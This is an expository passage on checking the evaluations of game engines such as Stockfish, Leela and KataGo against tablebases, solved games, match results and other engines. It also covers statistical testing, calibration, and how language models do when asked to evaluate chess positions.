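Wang and colleagues played on until KataGo lost its encircling groups, which showed that it had misjudged them. In chess endings with seven pieces or fewer, counting the kings, a tablebase gives the game value of every position, so testers can check an evaluation without playing on. Programmers have also solved a few complete games. Testers can compare evaluations with these answers to find errors, including ones that consistency checks would miss.

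### Building a tablebase

A tablebase program applies backward induction to a whole type of ending at once. For king and rook against king, it lists every legal position and marks the checkmates as "lost in 0". In one such checkmate, White's king is on c7, White's rook is on a3 and Black's king is on a7. Any position where White can checkmate in one move is "won in 1", such as the same position with the rook on e3 and White to move. A position is "lost in 2" if every Black move leads to one that is "won in 1". For example, if the rook is on e3 and Black's king is on a8 with Black to move, the king can only go to a7, so the position is "lost in 2".

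The program repeats the two steps until it finds no new wins or losses. The remaining positions are draws, for example because Black can capture the rook. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) reports that all 175,168 positions in this ending with White to move are wins in at most 16 moves.

A capture leads to an ending with one piece fewer, so programmers build the smaller tables first. Lichess' *7 piece syzygy tablebases are complete* reports that Bojun Guo generated the standard seven-piece set, called Syzygy, over five months in 2018.

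There are about 3.8 × 10^16 legal positions with eight pieces, nearly 100 times as many as with seven. In February 2026 the chess site Lichess announced tables that Marc Bourzutschky had generated for some of them. Lichess' *Op1* explains that the tables cover positions with an "opposing pair", a white and a black pawn facing each other on the same file. Neither pawn can promote before a capture, which leads to a seven-piece position with a known result. Without an opposing pair, promotions make the tables much harder to generate. To solve rook and three pawns against rook and pawn, for example, you first need the results of 175 other eight-piece endings.

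The new tables take up 63 tebibytes and contain only 1.3% of legal eight-piece positions. But about half of the eight-piece endings in real games have an opposing pair, probably because every game starts with eight of them. Bourzutschky's team has also solved some nine-piece positions with two opposing pairs, including one from a 2012 game between Carlsen and Levon Aronian. They don't expect a full eight-piece set soon.

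### Wins that take too long

White can win the longest seven-piece ending, but Black can hold out for 1,034 plies. This is far too long for the fifty-move rule, so a real game would end in a draw.

What an endgame table counts determines whether it shows that the fifty-move rule would prevent a win. Some tables store the number of moves to checkmate, and the new eight-piece tables store the number to checkmate or the next winning capture or promotion. Neither number is enough to tell whether the rule prevents the win. If the next winning capture is 70 moves away, for example, a pawn move before then may restart the count and save the win. Syzygy instead counts moves to the next capture or pawn move and takes the rule into account, so it is the safest choice for testing results under tournament rules.

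### Switching off the engine's own tables

Stockfish and Leela can both look up positions in tablebases during a search. This has to be switched off for a test, or the engine will copy the answers. Stockfish's evaluations near 200.00, for example, indicate tablebase wins, so comparing them with the tablebase would test only whether the lookup works. Both engines use tablebases only if the user has set the path to the files, so leaving that setting empty is enough.

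Stockfish plays almost as well without the tables. In a test posted in the forum thread *Tablebase suggestion*, a version without them scored 49.8% over 50,000 fast games against a copy with six-piece tables, a difference within the margin of error. This doesn't show that Stockfish evaluates endings correctly, because many games are decided long before six pieces are left, and the copy with tables spends time looking up positions.

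### Leela in small endings

Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, tested version 0.27 of Leela on nine types of ending with three or four pieces. They used every legal position in which some moves kept a win or draw and others did not, counting symmetrical positions once. Leela chose one move in each position, and the researchers counted it as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss.

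They compared two networks from the same training run. The weak one had received only 60 updates after starting from random play, while the strong one was the best available in May 2021. Without search, Leela played the move to which the network's policy gave the highest probability. The table shows the number of mistakes, including figures for 1,600 nodes from the longer thesis version, Haque's *On the Road to Perfection?* (2021):

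| Ending | Positions | Weak, no search | Strong, no search | Strong, 400 nodes | Strong, 1,600 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn v. bare king | 8,596 | 390 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Queen v. bare king | 20,743 | 109 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rook v. bare king | 24,692 | 69 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Queen v. queen | 2,055,004 | 175,623 | 3,075 | 36 | 6 |
| Queen v. rook | 1,579,833 | 141,104 | 4,011 | 46 | 1 |
| Rook v. rook | 2,429,734 | 177,263 | 252 | 0 | 0 |
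| Pawn v. pawn | 4,733,080 | 474,896 | 20,884 | 423 | 52 |
| Pawn v. queen | 4,320,585 | 449,807 | 6,132 | 13 | 4 |
| Pawn v. rook | 5,514,997 | 643,187 | 13,227 | 196 | 26 |

In the four-piece endings, training reduced the error rate without search from 10% to 0.23%. With 1,600 nodes, the strong network made 89 mistakes in 20.6 million positions. The weak network with 1,600 nodes still made mistakes in 0.39% of positions, a higher rate than the strong network had without search.

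The network alone made most of its mistakes at distances from mate that were rare in the tables, even when those distances were short. A search of 400 nodes corrected the mistakes at short distances, leaving only mistakes in positions further from mate. After a search of 1,600 nodes, 89 mistakes remained, 78 of them in endings with a pawn on each side or a pawn against a rook.

Haque also tested a random 1% of positions from a five-piece ending, queen and rook against queen. The strong network made mistakes in 1.86% of them without search and in 0.028% with 1,600 nodes, about 65 times its rate in four-piece endings. Haque chose this ending because it contains difficult positions, which explains part of the increase. Yet in the ending's longest win, at 131 plies, Leela ranked a winning move highest from the start.

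These tests count any move that keeps the win as correct, so an engine could make a "correct" move every time and still never give mate. To rule this out, the tester has to play the ending against every possible defense. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming* ran this check on a simple hand-designed network for king and rook against king. The network could force mate against every defense from only 8.7% of positions, although it mated one particular optimal defender from 61.8%.

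### Right moves with wrong evaluations

Counting wrong moves can miss wrong evaluations. In one of Haque's positions, White has a king on a7 and a queen on d3, and Black, to move, has a king on c6 and a queen on h1. Black wins by checking from g1 but only draws by checking from a1. After the check from a1, White's queen goes to a6 with check and the players exchange queens, leaving only the kings. The check from g1 first drives White's king away from a6, so this defense no longer works.

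Leela's network evaluated the position after the winning check at 0.35 from Black's point of view and the position after the drawing check at 0.01, so the search soon settled on the winning check. But the correct value of the position after that check was 1, so the network's evaluation was off by 0.65. The count of mistakes doesn't include this error.

In another position, both the move and the evaluation were wrong. White has a king on c4 and a pawn on c7, and Black has a king on a5 and a rook on b4. White is in check. Moving the king to d3 or d5 wins, but moving it to c3 only draws, because Black can then put the rook on b6. If White promotes to a queen, the rook checks on c6, and when the queen captures it, Black is stalemated. With White's king on d3, there would be no stalemate because Black's king could move to b4.

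Leela's network evaluated the drawing move at 0.91 and the two winning moves at 0.85 and 0.39. The search ranked the drawing move first until it had examined about 12,000 nodes, compared with the 400 that Fluri and colleagues used in their consistency tests.

Search can also replace a right move with a wrong one. In one pawn race, White has a king on a3 and a pawn on d2, and Black has a king on b1 and a pawn on g7. The policy ranked the winning move, d4, slightly higher, but the network evaluated it at only 0.11, compared with 0.15 for a king move that draws. After d4, both sides get a queen, and White then wins Black's queen with a series of checks. The network's evaluations reflected the win only near the end of this line, so Leela chose the drawing move until it had searched about 2,700 nodes. In a five-piece position, the search chose a winning move for the first 36 nodes, then drawing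 moves until it passed 80,000 nodes. This is a local case of the search pathology that Nau and Beal described.

### Comparing Stockfish with Leela

*Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) describes a similar test of Stockfish 15.1 and Leela 0.29 on 17 types of ending, using 1% of the positions in the five-piece endings. Without search, Stockfish made mistakes in 1.47% of won positions and 1.67% of drawn ones, while Leela made mistakes in 1.32% and 1.07%. Stockfish did better with three pieces and Leela in most endings with four. Stockfish was usually better in the five-piece endings, where two white pieces faced a single pawn. With a 400-node search, both engines made far fewer mistakes and the difference between them shrank.

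Bishop and knight against pawn was the hardest ending for both engines. Stockfish had an odd weakness with queen and rook against pawn, though it misplayed only 0.26% of the won positions. White was attacking the pawn in 87% of the won positions Stockfish misplayed, compared with 57.5% of those it played correctly. Capturing the pawn would usually have left Black with a bare king.

The comparison is weak evidence about which engine evaluates endings better. Sadmine and colleagues set both engines to an Elo rating of 2850 to make them equally strong. The Stockfish team's notes for version 16 explain that this setting reduces Stockfish's strength, so it may have caused some of the engine's mistakes. Stockfish's network also gives evaluations rather than move probabilities, so "without search" can't mean quite the same thing for the two engines.

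### Solved games

For a few games, exact answers extend beyond the endings. *Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) distinguishes three levels of solution. A game is ultra-weakly solved if we know the result of perfect play from the starting position. It is weakly solved if we also have a practical strategy that achieves this result from the start, and strongly solved if we know the result of perfect play from every position that can arise.

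Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues weakly solved checkers in 2007 and found that it is a draw. Their program had already become world champion, and *Learning to Play* (2026) credits much of Chinook's strength to a database of endings with up to eight pieces.

Takizawa weakly solved Othello, which is also a draw. The game has roughly 10^28 possible positions, but a proof can skip many of them because it needs only one good reply for each side to every move by the opponent. Takizawa used evaluations from Edax, a strong Othello program, to guess which positions with 36 empty squares would complete the proof. A modified Edax then solved those positions by exact search. If a guess was wrong, the program selected more positions to solve, so a wrong evaluation could make the proof longer but not invalidate it.

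A strong solution is the most useful kind for testing evaluations because it gives the result of every position, including those that good players would avoid. Böck (2025) produced one for Connect Four in *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 Connect-Four on Consumer Grade Hardware*. It is an 89.6-gigabyte table that took 47 hours to compute on a single processor core.

Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, compared learned evaluations with exact ones in Connect Four. They trained networks of different sizes by AlphaZero's method and used a solver to find the game values. They measured error as (z - v)², where v is the network's evaluation and z is the game value. Larger networks were more accurate, which is good evidence that this training can bring evaluations closer to the exact values as well as improve play.

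The network's errors were larger in positions that came up less often, even though most of these were late positions that the solver could finish much faster. Similarly, Haque found that Leela's network made more mistakes at distances from mate that were rare in the tables.

Neumann and Gros also found an exception to the rule that larger networks are better. In Oware, a game in which players move seeds around a board, the largest networks predicted results better in late positions but worse in early ones, and they played worse overall. An engine can therefore improve at endings without improving at openings. For this test, they compared predictions with the results of self-play rather than exact values. They link the problem to Oware games ending in a small number of nearly empty boards, and note that chess games don't converge like this.

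Strong programs can also be further from perfect than their results suggest. When John Romein and Henri Bal solved Oware, also called Awari, they checked the moves of two top programs that people had thought were almost perfect. One had chosen a correct move only 82% of the time, and the other 87% (Husna and Müller, 2025, *Analysing KataGo*).

### Go endings with exact answers

Go has no tablebases, because the board fills up instead of emptying. But near the end of a game, the contested areas often become independent, so a solver can work out each one separately and combine the results. Husna and Müller used such a solver to test KataGo version 1.12.4 on 22 problems composed by Elwyn Berlekamp and David Wolfe. In each, White moves first and can win by half a point.

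KataGo's strong network found a winning move in 58% of the problems without search and in 74% with 100 visits. More search didn't reliably help, since the success rate rose at first and then fell as the researchers increased the limit to 102,400 visits. On 126 mostly easier positions from perfectly played games, KataGo found a correct move 98% of the time with 100 visits. But one mistake can lose a game. When KataGo played against the solver from positions like these, with 500 visits per move, it kept the win in only 90.8% of games.

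In one of the composed problems, only a move at K1 wins. KataGo failed to settle on it even after more than 200,000 visits. *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play* (Haque, Husna and colleagues, 2024) reports that KataGo estimated the chance of winning at 30–34%, although perfect play guarantees a win. In another problem, KataGo gave high estimates to losing moves as well as winning ones.

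The 30–34% figure is badly wrong as a claim about the game value, but it may be a reasonable forecast of how often KataGo would win, since KataGo doesn't find the winning move.

### Fortresses and composed positions

Sometimes people can prove the game value of a position that is too large for any tablebase. The Penrose Institute published an extreme example in 2017 as a puzzle for computers:

| Side | Pieces |
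|---|---|
| White | king e2; pawns a2, b3, c4, c6 |
| Black | king a6; queen a5; rooks a4, b5; bishops e5, f4, g3; pawns a3, a7, b4, b6, c5 |

White can easily draw this position, even though Black is 29 points ahead by Shannon's piece values and chess engines at the time gave Black a decisive advantage. Black's queen, rooks and pawns are stuck behind one another unless White captures something. Black's king is stuck too, because White's pawn on c6 guards its only empty square, b7. Only Black's three bishops can move, and they all move on dark squares. White's pawns stand on light squares, so the bishops can't capture them. If White's king also stays on light squares, the bishops can never check it, and the game ends in a draw under the fifty-move rule.

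A search has trouble with a fortress like this because almost every line ends with Black still 29 points ahead, and the draw under the fifty-move rule is 100 plies away. Stockfish lowers its evaluation as the fifty-move count rises, but by less than half even just before the draw.

Consistency checks can miss an engine's error, because the engine can make the same error in all the related positions. A better warning sign is an evaluation that stays high for many moves while the stronger side makes no progress.

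Engines also make the opposite mistake. ChessBase's *cooks and finds with 8 piece tablebases* describes a position that an engine judged only slightly better for Black, although an eight-piece tablebase shows that Black is winning. An unchanging evaluation doesn't prove that a position is a fortress, because the engine may have missed a long winning plan.

Composers have long looked for positions that are hard to solve, and testers can use these positions. *Chess AI* (2021) compared Stockfish and Leela on Plaskett's Puzzle, a famous composed ending from the 1970s, and Stockfish did better. One puzzle isn't enough to show that Stockfish is better at such positions in general.

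The Stockfish team says the correction history, among other changes, helped version 18 evaluate fortresses. This is plausible, because the positions in a fortress usually share a pawn structure. But the team gives no test results, and the announcement of version 19 doesn't mention fortresses.

Blass (2026), in *Which engine is best in winning drawn tablebases endgames?*, remarks that Stockfish often evaluates drawn endings as 0.00 even without tablebases. This fits the team's description, but it is one user's impression and concerns drawn endings in general.

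No published test of fortress detection seems to cover current engines. A good test would mix proven fortresses with similar-looking positions that are won. Otherwise, an engine could do well just by moving every evaluation closer to zero.

### From endings to middlegames

These results don't give an error rate for middlegames. Leela made more mistakes with five pieces than with four, but the difficulty of an ending also depends on which pieces are left, so we can't extend the trend to a board with 25 pieces.

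Search probably helps less in middlegames, where most lines end in another complicated position that the network has to evaluate. With four pieces, a line often reaches checkmate, a promotion or a bare king within a few moves, and the resulting position is easy to evaluate.

However, networks learn mostly from positions that occur in games, and most tablebase positions are random arrangements that no player would ever reach. A network may well evaluate an ordinary middlegame more accurately than one of these endings. It is hard to know which effect is larger.

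The new eight-piece tables allow a test on positions closer to those players analyze. A tester could collect eight-piece endings from real games, keep those with an opposing pair, and have an engine without tablebases evaluate them. Some of these positions are very hard for people. In the ninth game of the 1984 world championship match between Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov, Black's only drawing move on move 66 was a bishop retreat to the corner. According to Lichess, it took about thirty years to establish this convincingly, and the new tables confirm it.

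## Checking evaluations against game results and other engines

Most positions have too many pieces for a tablebase, so testers use weaker evidence, mainly game results and the evaluations of other engines. Stockfish's developers rely on game results, accepting a change only if the new version does well enough against the old one. A new evaluation network has to pass the same kind of match as a new search rule.

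### How a change gets into Stockfish

The matches start from unbalanced openings, and the two versions play each opening twice, once with each color. Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics* explains that the test system scores each pair of games as a unit, which can bring the new version anything from 0 to 2 points. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260819-1620* (2026) gives the results of one such test, in which a new network played 376,800 games at a short time limit:

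| Points for the new version | Pairs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,226 |
| 0.5 | 44,985 |
| 1 | 96,614 |
| 1.5 | 44,392 |
| 2 | 1,183 |

Scoring games in pairs removes much of the luck. If an opening strongly favors White, each version tends to win its game as White, and the pair ends 1–1, showing no difference between them. Scored separately, the win and the loss both add noise. In this test, the variance of the score per game is 0.130 if you treat the games as independent and 0.066 if you calculate it from the pairs, so pairing about halves the number of games needed for a given precision.

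The developers don't fix the number of games in advance. They compare two hypotheses, for example that a change gains nothing and that it gains 2 rating points, and keep calculating which of them explains the results better. For games scored one at a time, the measure is the log-likelihood ratio:

LLR = W × ln(w₁/w₀) + D × ln(d₁/d₀) + L × ln(l₁/l₀)

W, D and L are the numbers of wins, draws and losses so far. The probability of a win is w₀ if the change gains nothing and w₁ if it gains 2 points, and the other symbols are the probabilities of a draw and a loss in the same two cases. The Go program Leela Zero has this formula in its code (Debian's *SPRT.cpp*). The test accepts the change when the LLR reaches 2.94 and rejects it when the LLR falls to -2.94.

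The number 2.94 is the natural logarithm of 19, so any series of results that ends in acceptance is at least 19 times as likely for a change worth 2 points as for a useless one. A change worth 2 points passes about 95% of the time, so a useless one passes at most 95%/19, or 5%, of the time.

A hypothesis about the rating gain determines the expected score but not the number of draws. In *The SPRT without draw model, elo model or whatever*, Michel proposed using the draw probability that best fits the results under each hypothesis. Stockfish's test system applies the same idea to the five possible results of a pair of games.

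The error rates hold only if the test runs until it reaches one of the two limits. If someone keeps checking the results and stops as soon as they look promising, they will often be stopping because of luck. In Michel's thread, one programmer's new version had scored 51.6% over 2,467 games, and a standard estimate gave a 98.8% probability that it was stronger. But the LLR was only 1.84, so the test had to continue.

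Stockfish's hypotheses are in "normalized Elo", which divides the gain by the spread σ of the results so that the draw rate and the choice of openings don't affect how long a test takes. The gain is g = 347.4 × (average score - 0.5)/σ. When the two hypotheses g₀ and g₁ are close together, the LLR after N games is approximately

LLR ≈ N × (g₁ - g₀) × (g - (g₀ + g₁)/2) / 347.4²

In the August test, the hypotheses were -1.75 and 0.25 because the developers only wanted to be sure that the network did no harm. The average score was 0.4991 and σ was 0.256, so g was -1.22, which is below the midpoint of -0.75. With unrounded figures, the formula gives -2.94, so the network failed the test.

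The network failed because it was slower. When the developers measured time in nodes, so that the slowdown had no effect, it passed after only 22,812 games. It also passed in games with much more time, and the developers adopted it. A match tests speed and accuracy together, so a network with better evaluations can lose because it takes longer to produce them.

A change to the search can also help at one time limit and hurt at another. Judging by the results in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260218-0454* (2026), a set of adjustments from February 2026 gained about 3 or 4 Elo points at very long time limits but lost about 6 at short ones.

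Most accepted changes add very little strength. For a change meant to make the engine stronger, the usual hypotheses are Elo gains of 0 and 2 in short games, then 0.5 and 2.5 in longer ones, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test*. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251117-1300* (2025) records a network that passed after 84,032 short games and 126,420 long ones, gaining about 1.5 Elo in both.

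### What a match measures

To convert a match score s into a rating difference, you calculate 400 × log₁₀(s/(1 - s)). Stockfish's documentation gives the example of a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws. The winner scored 19 + 39.5 = 58.5 points out of 100, so the difference is 400 × log₁₀(0.585/0.415), or about 60 Elo.

An engine that wins 19 games, loses 2 and draws 79 against another engine is about 60 Elo stronger by that score, with a 95% range of roughly 30 to 90 Elo. That difference seems small for such a one-sided match. If the engines were equally strong, the chance of winning at least 19 of the 21 decisive games would be about 1 in 9,000. The draws reduce the estimated difference, which would be 391 Elo without them.

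Results by game pair show the winner's superiority more clearly than the percentage score. In *Stockfish 20251130 rocks!*, Jouni (2025) posted a match in which a development version scored 56% against Stockfish 17, a gain of 42 Elo. It won 773 pairs and lost 183.

Match results are weak evidence of how well an engine evaluates any one position. Suppose an engine badly misjudges a position that comes up once in 10,000 games, and loses half a point each time as a result. Correcting the evaluation would raise its average score by 0.00005 points per game, or 0.03 Elo. With the spread of results in the August test, the engine would have to play about 100 million games before that gain was twice its standard error.

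A tester who cares about that position can start every game from it. After 10,000 games, the average score is within one percentage point of the expected score for those players. That expected score can differ from the game value, because both copies of the engine may overlook the same defense in all 10,000 games.

### Calibration is not enough

Since Stockfish's displayed probabilities don't affect its moves, a match can't test them. Instead, you group positions by the stated probability and compare it with what happened. Such a comparison is called a reliability table. Suppose an engine states White's chance of winning in 1,000 positions, and we have the result of one game from each:

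| Stated chance of a White win | Positions | White wins | Actual frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 400 | 60 | 15% |
| 50% | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| 90% | 400 | 340 | 85% |

This engine is slightly overconfident. White wins 85% of the time when the engine estimates White's winning chances at 90%, and 15% of the time when it estimates them at 10%.

White won 500 of the 1,000 games, so a forecaster who ignored the board and said 50% every time would be perfectly calibrated but useless for telling a good position from a bad one. Forecasts also need discrimination, which means that they differ between positions White tends to win and positions it tends not to win.

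The Brier score takes both into account. It is the average of (p - o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if White won and 0 otherwise, so lower is better. In a group of positions where the engine states p and White wins with frequency f, the average is

(p - f)² + f(1 - f)

The first term is the calibration error, and the second is the score that would remain if the stated probability were right for the group. For the 90% group, the sum is 0.0025 + 0.1275 = 0.13. The 10% group has the same score and the 50% group has 0.25, so the engine's Brier score is 0.8 × 0.13 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.154.

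If F is the frequency of White wins in all the games together, we can rearrange the score as

Brier score = F(1 - F) + average of (p - f)² - average of (f - F)²

The last term measures discrimination. It is large when the groups have very different results. Here F is 0.5, so F(1 - F) is 0.25 for every forecaster:

| Forecaster | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
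| The engine | 0.002 | 0.098 | 0.154 |
| Always 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.250 |
| The engine, corrected to 15%, 50% and 85% | 0 | 0.098 | 0.152 |
| The engine with 10% and 90% swapped | 0.450 | 0.098 | 0.602 |

Correcting this engine's calibration barely improves it, because nearly all of its advantage over the constant forecast comes from discrimination. But discrimination isn't enough either, since the swapped engine in the last row separates the positions equally well but gets them backwards.

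Brier scores are comparable only when they are calculated on the same games. If 98% of games are draws, someone who always gives a draw a 98% chance gets a score of 0.0196 for predicting draws, which looks excellent but requires no knowledge of chess. The useful comparison is between an engine's score and the score of this constant forecast on the same games.

Better predictions don't guarantee better play. Stockfish's networks learn by reducing a similar prediction error. In the forum thread *Pytorch NNUE training*, gladius reported that the best Stockfish network at the time had a worse error than its strength suggested, and concluded that the error was related to playing strength but didn't represent it. In *NNUE loss function, why MSE?*, a programmer replying to Tijink wrote that networks that predict wins, draws and losses directly play significantly better when trained on squared error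 than on the logarithmic penalty. Both penalties are lowest, on average, when the probabilities are exactly right, so they differ only in how they weigh the remaining errors.

### Opening rankings from a few hundred games

People who use engine games to judge positions often rely on too few games. *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look* (Flick, Jensen and colleagues, 2026) compares ten first moves for White and ten Black replies to 1. e4, using 17,400 games between weakened copies of Stockfish 15.1. Each move had 290 games at each of three strength settings.

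The best-scoring first move was 1. e4 at the weakest setting, 1. d4 at the middle one and 1. Nf3 at the strongest. These changes may reflect luck rather than playing strength, because each opening's win rate, measured over 290 games, has a 95% range about 11 percentage points wide. If all ten openings were equally good, the best and worst would still typically differ by about 9 points through luck alone. The actual difference was 12 to 14 points for White's moves and 8 to 10 for Black's replies.

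Flick and colleagues found no reliable evidence that the differences between openings changed with strength. This doesn't rule out such a change, because their test had only a 39% chance of detecting a 12-point shift in a single opening.

They also simulated how often the top-ranked opening is actually the best. Suppose the true win rates of ten openings have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, near the top of the range their data suggest. After 290 games each, the top-ranked opening is the best only 44% of the time, though the best opening is in the top three 78% of the time. Raising the 44% to 80% takes about 5,000 games per opening.

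The move 1. d3 had won 40.0% of its games, compared with 46.9% for the other first moves. Flick and colleagues set the hypothesis that 1. d3 was weaker, then tested it in 2,700 new games. The gap shrank, with 1. d3 winning 37.4% and the others 40.0%. The remaining difference could easily be luck, though a real weakness is still possible.

Win rates can also exaggerate a change in White's advantage when the draw rate changes. Between the weakest and the strongest setting, White's expected score fell only from about 53.4% to 51.8%. White's win rate fell much more, from 51.0% to 42.4%, because draws rose from 1.1% to 16.2%. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a rewritten program on a different computer, the weakest setting drew 18.8% of its games instead of 1.1%.

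The three settings didn't fit on one rating scale. The middle setting won all 200 of its games against the weakest, and the strongest scored 93.8% against the middle one. Based on those results, the Elo system predicts that the strongest should win practically every game against the weakest, but it scored only 93.9% and was checkmated 18 times. A rating gained against one opponent may not carry over to another, as KataGo's losses to a beginner-level attacker also show.

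These results test evaluations only as expected scores, and only for weakened engines that had a hundredth of a second per move. They don't establish the game value of any opening. The researchers' Connect Four games show how much expected score and game value can differ. With perfect play, the first player wins only by starting in the center column. When a weak program played itself, the first player won 63.1% of games after starting in the center and between 32% and 45% after starting in the other columns. These win rates identified the right move, but only because the difference was so large.

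### Equal for the engine, unequal for people

Park (2026), in *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal*, examined 1,661 opening positions that Stockfish 18 evaluated within 10 centipawns of zero at depth 28. Each was common enough on Lichess to study, and together they occurred 16.1 million times in games from October 2025.

To allow for differences in strength, Park predicted White's score in each game from the players' ratings and the time limit. A position's skew is the average difference between the actual score and this prediction. Park split the players' accounts into two groups and measured every skew once in each group.

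The skews in one group predicted those in the other, which wouldn't happen if they were only luck. The slope was 0.69, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that the skew carries over in full. The comparison was between positions from the same opening family, so the slope doesn't just reflect that some openings suit White. Measurement noise lowers the slope, and for the 150 most common positions, where there is less noise, it was 0.94. The October skews also predicted those in games from June 2026, with a slope of 0.90.

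The skews are typically about 2 percentage points of White's score. In 71 positions, the skew was at least 5 percentage points in the same direction in both groups, while chance would produce about 24 such positions. Near equality, an advantage of about 50 rating points would raise a player's score by 5 percentage points. Some of the 71 positions are full of tactics, but others are quiet.

Park's prediction curve is an example of good calibration without discrimination. Its average error was only 0.0002 in the group of players that Park hadn't used to fit it. It still missed the skews of individual positions because it used information about the players but not the board.

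Stockfish's evaluations of these positions may still be correct despite these results. Each position could be a draw with perfect play, and Stockfish may well draw nearly all its games against itself from there. But 0.00 is a poor estimate of the expected score for two particular people if one side is harder to play. Park also found that the side with the worse results thinks longer over its move. This could be because its position is harder or because its opponents have prepared the line at home, and the data aren't enough to separate the two explanations.

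### A longer search as the reference

Park also checked the evaluations by searching to depth 36. At that depth, 267 of the 1,661 positions fell outside the 10-centipawn band, although Park had already required their evaluations to be fairly stable at lower depths. The skews remained without those 267 positions.

A longer search is good at finding errors that come from a missed line. If it finds a forced mate, that result is about as certain as a tablebase's. *Beyond Accuracy*, the study of language models described below, used Stockfish at depth 12 as its reference for positions with a single legal move, and that search found no forced mates. A later search to depth 18 found that 224 of the 2,179 evaluations compared with ordinary Stockfish scores were for positions with a forced mate, so the reference scores in those cases were badly wrong.

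Searching longer helps much less when the network misjudges every position where the search stops, as can happen with fortresses in chess and encircling groups in Go.

A reference engine doesn't have to be perfect if it is much more accurate than the player it is testing. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) used Stockfish 17.1 at depth 30 to measure how much each move by a language model worsened its position. On boards with randomly placed pieces, models that didn't reason before answering played about as badly as a program choosing legal moves at random. An error of 20 centipawns in the reference engine's evaluations would hardly affect this finding, but it could change the result of a comparison between Stockfish 18 and Stockfish 19.

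### A second engine as the reference

When two engines disagree about the same question, at least one is wrong. Agreement is harder to interpret. Suppose both engines' errors have a typical size of σ and a correlation of r. Their disagreement then has a typical size of

σ × √(2(1 - r))

Any error that two engines share cancels out when their evaluations are compared. If each engine is typically off by 10 percentage points of expected score and their errors are independent, their evaluations typically differ by 14 points. If their errors have a correlation of 0.9, the evaluations typically differ by only 4.5 points. A user who saw the engines agree that closely might trust both to within 5 points, although each is typically off by 10.

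Stockfish and Leela are likely to share errors because Stockfish's network was trained on Leela's evaluations. But Stockfish's much smaller network copies those evaluations imperfectly, and the two engines search very differently, so one may find a tactic that the other misses. Agreement between them is probably better evidence that neither has missed a short combination than that both have judged a blocked position correctly.

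How often the engines agree also depends on the tolerance. Leela agreed with Stockfish that 1,660 of Park's 1,661 positions were equal, but Park counted any Leela evaluation between -0.15 and 0.15 as equal, or an expected score from 42.5% to 57.5%. In Stockfish's own model, a change of 10 centipawns from zero moves the expected score by less than one percentage point. Leela's agreement rules out serious errors that Leela can detect, but it can't confirm Stockfish's evaluations to within 10 centipawns.

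The eight-piece tablebases would show directly how often two engines misjudge the same position. If each engine misjudged 2% of the positions independently, both would be wrong in only 0.04% of them. If both were wrong in nearly 2%, their errors would almost always coincide. An engine trained without Leela's data, or Stockfish 15.1 with its handwritten formula, should give more independent evaluations, but a weaker engine will also disagree more often with evaluations that are correct.

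When two engines disagree, it helps to play the first engine's main line on the board and let the second analyze each position. If the second engine's evaluation suddenly moves toward the first's, the second engine probably missed something in that line. If neither evaluation changes, the disagreement is about judgment, and games played from the position can at least show which engine better predicts the results.

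### Language models that agree with Stockfish but not with themselves

*Beyond Accuracy* compared agreement with a reference and consistency directly. Its researchers asked six language models from late 2025 to evaluate chess positions in centipawns, and measured how far the answers were from those of Stockfish 16.1 at depth 10. They then changed the positions in ways that should preserve the evaluation or reverse its sign, by swapping the colors, reflecting the board or describing the same position in words instead of standard notation. The last column shows how often the two answers were more than 300 centipawns apart, leaving out pairs where the model gave no answer or claimed a forced mate:

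| Model | Average distance from Stockfish (centipawns) | Inconsistent pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 330 | 13.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 362 | 17.2% |
| Kimi K2 Turbo | 394 | 16.5% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 443 | 14.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 595 | 39.6% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 736 | 40.9% |

The two models furthest from Stockfish were also the least consistent, so closeness to Stockfish and consistency are related. But even the model closest to Stockfish gave evaluations that differed by more than the value of a knight in about one pair in eight.

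The models rarely gave similar scores to a pawnless board and the same board rotated by 180 degrees, although the two should get the same score. Grok 4.1 Fast was the most consistent, with scores within 300 centipawns of each other in 10.6% of the 500 pairs, but it was also the model furthest from Stockfish. GPT-5.1 gave ordinary scores to both boards in 366 pairs, and the two scores differed by more than 300 centipawns in 352 of them.

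The average gap hid much of this because it excluded pairs in which a model refused to evaluate the rotated board or claimed a forced mate on it. Some models did so often, and DeepSeek Chat's average covered only 32 of the 500 pairs. GPT-5.1 had the largest average gap on rotated boards mainly because it answered more often.

The boards were unusual because the researchers had made them by playing random moves and then removing all the pawns. In 223 pairs, the original board also had castling rights that the rotated one lacked. But the six models refused to evaluate the original boards far less often, 355 times in total compared with 1,367 for the rotated boards. In 818 of the refusals after rotation, the reason given was that one side had more than one king, which was never true. Many of the failures therefore began with misreading the board.
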